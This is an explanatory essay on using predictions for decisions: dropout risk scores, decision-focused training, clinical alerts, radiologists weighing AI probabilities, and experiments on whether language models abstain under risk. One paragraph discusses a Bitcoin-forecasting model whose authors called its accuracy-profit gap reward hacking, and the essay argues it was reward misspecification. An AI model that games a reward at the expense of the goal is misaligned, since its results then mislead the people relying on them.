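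*Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a predictor can do well at performative prediction either by learning to forecast better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Only a predictor with enough influence can steer people, and a platform that decides what millions of people see has far more influence than a small clinic's model. When the accuracy score of a system like that platform rises, it may mean only that people have become more predictable.

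### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for every pupil in the middle grades, to warn them which pupils might not finish high school on time. If schools used the warnings to help those pupils, some of the predictions should have turned out wrong. The department calculated the scores from more than 40 facts, such as test results, absences, family income and school size, and labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk each year. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, to see who finished high school on time.

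The system ranked pupils well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Its predicted probabilities of graduating were too low. Perdomo and colleagues say this generally does not harm ranking, but the size of the error differed between groups. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35, while other pupils had scores of around 0.6. A school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

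To test whether the labels helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which treats a cut-off as a natural experiment. A pupil just below the line for the high-risk label is almost identical to one just above it, except that the first gets priority for help. If the label works, pupils just below the line should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it. Among 1,888 pupils very close to the line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about equal to the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12, so the true effect could be zero. The method also doesn't measure the effect on pupils far below the line, who were at much greater risk.

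If the effect was small, one possible reason is that a school cannot work out what to do from a risk score alone. The department recommended attending to high-risk pupils first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no set guidelines for acting on the scores and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received, so it is impossible to tell whether pupils got help that didn't work or got no help.

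Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the other. School and district facts predicted graduation this well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Within a given school environment, graduation was only weakly related to individual characteristics. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all its dropouts.

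Of the pupils chosen by the full model, 39% fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those chosen by school-level facts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this seven-point gap makes no difference to the decision. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. That holds only if help adds the same number of points for everyone. If it prevented a fixed share of dropouts instead, the gain would be about a fifth larger in the full model's group, because more of its pupils fail to graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found no differences in effect between kinds of pupil, but their estimates were so uncertain that they could easily have missed some. Help could also have a larger effect on the pupils chosen by school-level facts, since they had better attendance and marks.

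The school-based method overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. Its main advantage is that it suggests different actions, such as smaller classes or better buildings, which go to schools rather than individuals. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at the school level was "much more actionable". A department choosing where to spend money needs to know which schools are failing their pupils, and an accurate list of individual pupils at risk shows this only indirectly. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

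### Training for accuracy and training for the decision

A prediction can leave out what someone needs to know to act, even when the action has no effect on the predicted event. A small trader cannot noticeably move the price of Bitcoin, so past prices are a fair record of what would have happened without the trade. But a prediction of direction alone is not enough, because the trader also needs to know how far the price will move.

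Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling from daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They trained it first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for the right format. The trained model classified days significantly more accurately than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading.

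A trader can lose money by following the more accurate of two models. If Bitcoin rises by 1% on nine days out of ten and falls by 15% on the other, a model that always predicts a rise is right on nine days, but a trader who follows it loses 7%. A second model predicts the crash but also wrongly predicts falls on four of the other days. It is right on only six days, yet a trader who holds Bitcoin only when this model predicts a rise gains 5%. *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) notes that trading costs can also wipe out the gains of even a highly accurate model.

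Jang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the reward and the goal, and also call it reward hacking. The first description fits better, because the model learned to do what it was rewarded for rather than exploiting a loophole. The experiment is a single case with a small model in a volatile market, where a few large moves can determine the return. It shows that accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do, nor that a reward for profit would have worked better.

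One approach is to train the model for the decision itself. In the usual method, predict-then-optimise, engineers train a model to be accurate, and a second program then picks the action that would be best if the predictions were true. In decision-focused learning, engineers instead train the model on how well the actions its predictions lead to turn out. They usually train it to minimise regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action in hindsight.

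The two methods give priority to different errors. Suppose again that acting costs 10 and averts a loss of 100, so the threshold is 10%. A forecast of 60% for a true risk of 30% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score but does no harm, because acting is right at either figure. A forecast of 12% for a true risk of 8% adds only 0.0016, but it triggers an action that costs 10 to avert an average loss of 8. Ordinary training would mainly correct the first error, and decision-focused training the second. The difference matters most when a model is too simple, or has too little data, to be accurate in every case.

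Decision-focused training has several drawbacks. Most small changes in a forecast leave the action unchanged, so the usual method of improving a model in small steps gets no signal, and engineers have to substitute a smoother approximation of the true cost. Training may also require solving the decision problem again at every step, which is slow for problems like routing a fleet of lorries. The model suits only the costs used in training. The raisin driers and the road gritters could share one calibrated forecast of rain or frost, but each would need their own decision-focused model and would have to retrain it when prices changed. The outputs may also no longer be calibrated probabilities like the 60% above, which makes it harder to tell a bad judgement from a bad action when something goes wrong.

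The method also cannot make up for records that lack the relevant comparison. If a hospital treated everyone, a model trained on its records to minimise deaths still cannot learn what happens to untreated patients.

### When a prediction is enough

Many decisions can be made without estimating what the action would change. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued this in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) by comparing two decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance has to know whether dancing causes rain.

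An action can change the payoff directly, for a given outcome, or indirectly, by changing the outcome. Carrying an umbrella has only the direct effect, because it doesn't change the weather. We know without running an experiment that an umbrella keeps us dry in the rain and is a nuisance otherwise. The only uncertainty is whether it will rain, so a better forecast leads to better decisions.

Prescribing antibiotics can be a problem of this type. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* gives every prescription a cost β, because overuse breeds resistance, and a benefit α only if the patient has a bacterial infection. The prescription cannot change whether the infection is bacterial, which is already settled when the doctor decides. Prescribing is worthwhile when the chance p of a bacterial infection is greater than β/α, which is the cost-loss rule again.

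A prescribing rule can improve on doctors' decisions even when α and β are unknown. If doctors write 100 prescriptions and 40 of them go to patients with bacterial infections, a rule that treats 40 such patients with only 80 prescriptions is better for any positive β. This assumes that all bacterial infections benefit equally from treatment. If some are dangerous and others clear up by themselves, the rule could treat the same number of infections but choose patients who benefit less, so the doctor would again need to know the effect of treatment on each patient.

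It therefore helps to predict something that the action cannot alter. A council that forecasts freezing nights can check its forecasts against the thermometer however often it salts the roads, because salt does not change the air temperature. If it forecasts crashes instead, successful salting makes its records harder to interpret, because a night without crashes could mean either that the salt worked or that the forecast was wrong. But to decide when to salt, a council that forecasts freezing also needs to know roughly how many crashes salt prevents, which the temperature records don't show.

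## Passing the judgement and its uncertainty to whoever must act

A model can predict exactly what a decision depends on and still be of little use if the people who act receive only part of the prediction. Suppose two teams in different towns each look after 300 patients, of whom 100 have a 5% risk of a medical crisis, 100 have a 20% risk and 100 have a 60% risk. A model gives every patient the correct probability. A crisis costs 100. One team prevents crises by phoning patients, which costs 10 per patient, and the other has to visit them, which costs 40. By the cost-loss rule, the phone team should act when a patient's risk is above 10% and the visiting team when it is above 40%.

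| What the team receives | Phone team's total | Visiting team's total |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | 2,500 | 6,500 |
| A flag on patients above 50% | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| A flag on patients above 15% | 2,500 | 8,500 |
| Nothing (same action for everyone) | 3,000 | 8,500 |

If the phone team sees the probabilities, it calls 200 patients at a cost of 2,000, and 5 of the patients it doesn't call have a crisis, at a loss of 500. If it sees only a flag on patients above 50%, it calls 100 patients at a cost of 1,000, and 25 of the patients it doesn't call have a crisis, at a loss of 2,500. The 50% cut-off suits the visiting team perfectly. Lowering it to 15% helps the phone team, but the visiting team then makes 100 extra visits that each cost 40 and prevent an average loss of 20. No single cut-off suits both teams, because the phone team needs one between 5% and 20% and the visiting team needs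 one between 20% and 60%.

For the phone team, the flag at 50% is worse than no forecast, because without a forecast the team could call everybody at a cost of only 3,000. The flag at 15% is worthless to the visiting team. The flagged patients have an average risk of 40%, and at that risk visiting all of them costs the same as visiting nobody.

Three colours with boundaries at 10% and 40% would serve both teams, as long as the phone team acted on yellow and red and the visiting team only on red. The colours would stop working for a new team whose threshold fell inside a band, or for the same teams if their costs changed. A sentence such as "this patient may be at risk" has no fixed boundaries, so each reader has to guess how much risk it means.

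When one program passes a judgement to another, the uncertainty is usually lost in the format of the tool call, the structured message that asks the second program to do something. For example, an agent may conclude that a supplier is running late and set the "supplier status" field to "late". The field looks the same whether the agent was 55% or 99% sure, and the receiving program treats it as a fact. If a plan depends on three such judgements, each independently 80% likely to be true, there is only a 51% chance that all three are true.

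The probability passed along with a judgement may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A program that receives the probability may therefore have to correct it before using it.

### Probabilities reliable enough for the decision

How reliable the probabilities must be depends on who will use them. Full calibration is a reasonable demand for a single yes-or-no event, but it is very hard to meet when there are many possible outcomes. For example, a classifier for seven skin conditions gives each patient a list of seven probabilities. It is fully calibrated if, among all patients with the same list, the conditions occur in those proportions. Few patients share a list, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

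Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement called decision calibration. Each user has a loss for every combination of action and outcome, and a decision rule that turns predictions into actions. Predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of users if, for every loss and every decision rule in the set,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))].

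Here p̂ is the prediction, δ(p̂) is the action the rule chooses, and ℓ is the loss. Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, and Y is the actual outcome. The left side is the average loss a user would expect from the predictions, and the right side is the average loss the user actually suffers. When the two are equal, each user knows their average loss in advance and cannot lower it by switching to the decision rule of another user in the set.

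One can check this by sorting cases by the action they would trigger and seeing whether the predictions are right on average within each group. Suppose the model gave half of the patients at 60% risk a probability of 50% and the other half 70%. It would no longer be calibrated, but the phone team and the visiting team would act exactly as before, and their expected costs would still be right because the errors cancel out. A third team, whose action costs 65, would wrongly treat the 50 patients given 70%, paying 65 each to avert an average loss of 60.

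Developers often check only the confidence a model assigns to its top answer: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Zhao and colleagues prove that this check is enough for users who choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", but people use predictions for such choices only a tiny part of the time. A surgeon also needs to know how likely the dangerous alternatives are. If a classifier labels lesions "harmless mole" with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, it passes the check whether the other 20% are melanomas or some other harmless blemish.

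Zhao and colleagues tried their method on a skin classifier that was about 90% accurate. They assumed a hospital was deciding whether to treat, with the heaviest losses for untreated malignant conditions. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the classifier's probabilities implied. After recalibration, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of losses, decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users would know what losses to expect.

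The method needs a manageable amount of data when users have few actions to choose from, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be impractical. The guarantee also holds only on average over many patients, and only for users who act on the prediction alone. It doesn't cover a doctor who has to combine the prediction with what she learned from examining the patient.

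### How radiologists weigh a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors do this. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease in cases drawn from 324 past patients. They always saw the chest X-ray, and in some cases they also saw an AI's exact probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

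The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average brought their estimates no closer to the specialists' diagnosis. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

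Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

Double counting of this kind can make a decision worse. Suppose 20% of similar patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has detected only the same shadow and also reports 50%. The probability is still 50%, because the AI's report adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. One who also underweights the AI might multiply them by only two and get 67%.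 Either radiologist might order a procedure that would make sense only above 60%.

Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's information but would not make decisions worse than having no AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows mathematically that an informative AI signal can worsen decisions when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. Telling doctors what the AI's estimate is based on, as well as how confident it is, would therefore help. However, many of the radiologists misjudged the overlap even though they knew the AI used only the X-ray.

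Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, until doctors learn to combine their own reading with the AI's output properly, most cases are best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. The gains from dividing cases this way may be small. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used part of the same data to choose the best arrangement for each case. On a scale where a perfect estimate scores 1, this raised the average score by 0.025 over the best single arrangement, even if radiologists' time cost nothing.

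Experience does not seem to remove the differences in how doctors use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. After several years, they still varied widely in how they used it. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The early fall could mean that they had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped questioning it.

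### Alerts, lists and messages in hospitals

The radiologists in the experiment had the AI's probabilities in front of them. On a busy ward, staff may never look at a prediction. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) describe five ways in which hospitals deliver them:

| Format | How it works | What is known |
|---|---|---|
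| Interruptive alert | Staff must close a window before they can go on | Prompts action, but staff start to ignore frequent alerts |
| Passive display | A score or icon appears in the patient's record | Does not interrupt, but is easy to overlook |
| Worklist | Staff see a list of high-risk patients, sometimes ranked | Helps a team with limited time to set priorities; at one hospital, staff could act on only about 25% of the patients listed as likely to be readmitted |
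| Linked order set | The alert opens a set of recommended tests and treatments | Little evidence on outcomes |
| Message to a team | The system pages particular staff | In one surgical intensive care unit, the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours, in a small study with no concurrent control group |

A ranked worklist preserves more of the prediction than a flag does, so a team can start at the top and stop when it runs out of time. The list also needs the probabilities, because ranks alone don't show where further action stops being worthwhile.

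*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways to show clinicians a model's estimate of a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The trial compared 596 visits to neurology clinics where the estimate was 2% or more. Clinicians got an icon in the patient's record at every visit, and at about half of the visits, chosen at random, they also got a pop-up. They decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those without it.

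The effect was smaller in the patients' notes, which recorded an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with only the icon. A year earlier, before either format existed, the figure for similar patients was 8%, so the icon alone seems to have achieved nothing. The trial cannot show whether the pop-up prevented harm, because the researchers found no suicidal episodes in either group during the next 30 days. The pop-up appeared at fewer than 4% of all visits to these clinics, and clinicians might have responded less often if they had seen it more.

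Alert fatigue means that staff who get too many alerts tend to stop responding to them properly. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score that produced 175,357 alerts at two hospitals, with more than 100 a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the system had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. By contrast, nurses responded promptly to nearly all alerts from a sepsis model that averaged 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and deaths fell after it was introduced.

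*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 studies of predictive models in clinical use. Alert fatigue came up in 11 of the 18 studies with interruptive alerts and in 3 of the 22 with passive displays. Of the 32 studies that measured patients' outcomes, 22 reported an improvement. These results probably overstate the benefit, because most of the studies were observational and hospitals have less reason to publish failures.

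The threshold for an alert should account for fatigue, including both the time staff spend reading false alarms and the genuine alarms they later miss because they have stopped looking. A pop-up should therefore have a higher threshold than a worklist built on the same model. Hospital staff make a similar point in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, which proposes that the degree of interruption should match the seriousness of the problem. The study's findings also suggest that poor alerts survive because administrators regarded an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, whereas the staff who received it wanted it to change patients' care.

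An alert may also work better when it names the missing action. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* summarises a trial with 1,310 heart-failure patients in which an alert showed whether a patient was missing any of the four recommended classes of drug. Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had been prescribed an additional class, compared with 18.7% of the others.

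### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of how a colour-coded interface affected patients' outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, entered their notes into an electronic record. For 52 randomly chosen officers, the language model GPT-4o checked the notes, gave advice and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. Another 51 officers used the same record without the model. The colour showed how serious a problem was, but not how likely it was to be real.

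The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted figure can favour the AI while the raw rates favour the control group because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

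In absolute terms, the best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, but the results are barely compatible with an effect that large. A noticeable increase in failures is also unlikely. However, the results are compatible with both no effect and a prevention of a quarter of failures, which would be well worth the cost of four US cents per patient. The trial also provides little evidence about rare harms. There were only 33 serious adverse events, including 6 deaths, and detecting a modest difference in these would take more than 100,000 patients.

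The officers' work did appear to improve. Specialists reviewed the notes of 2,000 consultations, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, while the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received antibiotics correctly. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 40,000 consultations in the same clinics, which linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

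Officers often did not fully follow the AI's advice. The specialists reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The specialists considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some of those responses may have been reasonable, because the officers had met the patients. Even so, the low uptake is one likely reason good advice had no clear effect on outcomes. Another is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the AI, which left little to improve.

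### What people infer from a model's words

Members of the public usually get a language model's judgement as a few paragraphs of text and have to work out from the text how far to trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. This confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing.

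Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell which answers were correct. They did respond sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

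The participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and overall they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if people can do something better than accept it, such as ask an expert or run a test, and the experiment offered no such option.

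In a conversation, information can also go missing on its way to the model. The medical study by Bean and colleagues shows losses in both directions. It randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They mentioned one in about 69% of cases when talking with participants, whose final answers included one in fewer than 34.5%. The first drop, of about 26 percentage points, came from what people told the models and how the models responded. The second, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the person's answer. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their usual sources as for those who used a model.

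Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The scoring required only one correct condition and did not penalise wrong ones, so someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69%.

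Developers cannot easily find such failures without real users. When Bean and colleagues used a language model to play the patients instead of human participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

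### Students who gained from a model's advice

Medical students did much better with one of the same models, GPT-4o, in a trial. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases. All the students could use ordinary sources such as web searches, and half could also use the model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone.

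The procedure prevented much of the loss that Bean and colleagues saw. Students had to enter the full case with a standard prompt, and do so again if they left anything out. The prompt asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. The students also had enough medical training to question the answers, and had already written down their own diagnosis. The trial did not test these features separately, so it cannot show which mattered most. Students with the model also got a second attempt at each case and spent longer on it, 505 seconds on average against 287. The cases came from a public teaching website, so they may have been in the model's training data.

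The students did better than the model because they corrected more errors than they introduced. The 34 students with the model made 102 diagnoses, and the model's first suggestion was right in 73 of them. Students reached the correct diagnosis in 14 of the 29 cases where the model was wrong, but they rejected a correct suggestion and got the case wrong 8 times. The net gain of 6 cases is the difference between the model's accuracy of 71.6% and the students' 77.5%.

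The model could also mislead students. In one case, about a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, it usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. The share of students with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before using the model to 52.9% afterwards. By then 38.2% chose the childhood disease, which only one of them had considered most likely before. Two students asked the model about the age limit for that disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

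Using the model also made the students' confidence less informative. Before they used it, the more confident students were more often right. Afterwards, the students were more confident on average, but their confidence was no longer detectably related to whether they were right. A senior doctor can therefore no longer use such a student's confidence to judge whether a diagnosis needs checking. AI advice does not always have this effect. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists who worked with an AI became more accurate and also better at knowing when they were right.

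## Deciding when to act and when to hold back

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test before treating the patient. An AI system can also hold back by declining to answer, asking for help or leaving things as they are, which researchers call abstention.

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores 0. If the system's chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c) × k on average. This is more than 0 when

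c > k/(1 + k).

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the good, k is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

Take a system that faces 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 60% chance on the other 40:

| Policy | Points if a mistake costs 1 | Points if a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | −90 |
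| Answer only the 60 surer questions | 54 | 30 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 |

Answering everything gives 81 right answers in both columns, yet it is the best policy in one and the worst in the other.

Holding back often does harm too, as when a patient gets worse while waiting for a specialist. If abstaining loses *a* points, the threshold for answering falls to (*k* − *a*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 9 and *a* = 1, it is 80%. The rule also works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. A system that wrongly assigned a 95% chance of being right to each of the 100 questions would follow the rule, answer them all and lose 90 points.

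### Telling models what a mistake costs

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models apply this rule. In its experiment, RiskEval, the prompt stated how many points a wrong answer would lose, and the model could answer or abstain. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, which correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. The questions came from three benchmarks, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that most of the models usually got wrong.

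The models kept answering almost everything, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to the model's stated confidence. These are the results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

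| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that followed the rule | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule raised all ten models' scores by between 0.31 and 0.69. But every score stayed below 0, so the models would have done better by refusing every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are and fail to act on it. That explains only part of the problem on this benchmark, because the models' stated confidence was also far too high. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 84 percentage points.

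GPT-5-nano most clearly failed to act on its stated beliefs. When it broke the rule, its confidence was on average about 46 points away from the threshold, compared with only about 7 points for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini mostly broke the rule by answering when it was slightly less confident than required, and its larger fault was overconfidence.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict RiskEval. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The contracts were chosen so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Every model overestimated its chances, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly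 broke even. Each model's decisions were approximately rational given its own estimates.

The two results are compatible. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices, so a model that always used the same threshold could pass their test. Wang and colleagues varied the stakes, so their test detects a threshold that doesn't change.

### Market data that makes models answer

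A system may be unsure because it lacks a fact, or because nobody can know the answer yet, as with a future coin toss. Research can help only in the first case. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied the second case using short-term market prices.

Each of 12 models played an analyst whose client asked whether the price of an asset would be higher ten trading days later. The model could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the current date, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal chose 40 cases that were balanced between rises and falls, all dated after the models' training data ended, and varied what the model saw:

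| Information shown | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of indicators that traders use | 54.0% |
| The same panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Models also answered more often when they had more data. In a separate test, seven models answered 0% of questions when shown no indicators, 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

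To test whether the information itself made the difference, Aggarwal replaced it with false data. In 24 cases, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, which Aggarwal calls "no panel" although it still showed recent prices and two indicators. They answered 37.6% of the time with a full panel of real data, 38.3% when six of the indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% when every number on the panel was false.

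The experiment shows that the models' willingness to answer did not depend on the data being true. Aggarwal concludes that the models answer because the data is presented authoritatively, which goes a little further than the evidence. The false numbers were plausible and consistent with each other, so a careful analyst who trusted the panel would also have treated the false version like the real one. Answering was a mistake because even the real panel could not predict the price.

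The averages hide large differences between models. The last column shows how often they answered unpredictable questions in a further experiment on cryptocurrency, sport and weather:

| Model | Short panel | Full real panel | False indicators | Crypto, sport and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
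| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

Three Claude models account for about three-quarters of the increase from the short panel to the full one. Four models never answered in the false-data experiment, although one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring program could not read. One set of questions is weak evidence of how cautious a model is in general. Haiku looks cautious and Opus reckless in the last column, but Haiku answered more often than Opus with the full market panel.

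In the crypto, sport and weather experiment, Aggarwal also asked questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models never declined these and got one of 859 wrong, so they could read the panel. They could also recognise an unpredictable question when asked. When told to classify the market question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and then almost never answered it. This instruction cut the share of cases answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

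### What the stated probabilities add

The models' probabilities changed much less than their actions. Their average distance from 50% was 4.7 points with the question alone and 7.7 points with the full panel, while the share of cases answered rose by about 48 percentage points. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer. The first average therefore probably covers about 30 answers, and the second 257 answers to a different mix of cases.

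Most of the answers also gave probabilities close to 50%. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50%, the models answered 7.5% of cases with the full panel. A client who hears that the chance of a rise is 53% learns little more than one who hears that nobody can know. The abstention rule still favours giving that answer if the 53% is sound and a wrong call loses no more than a right one gains.

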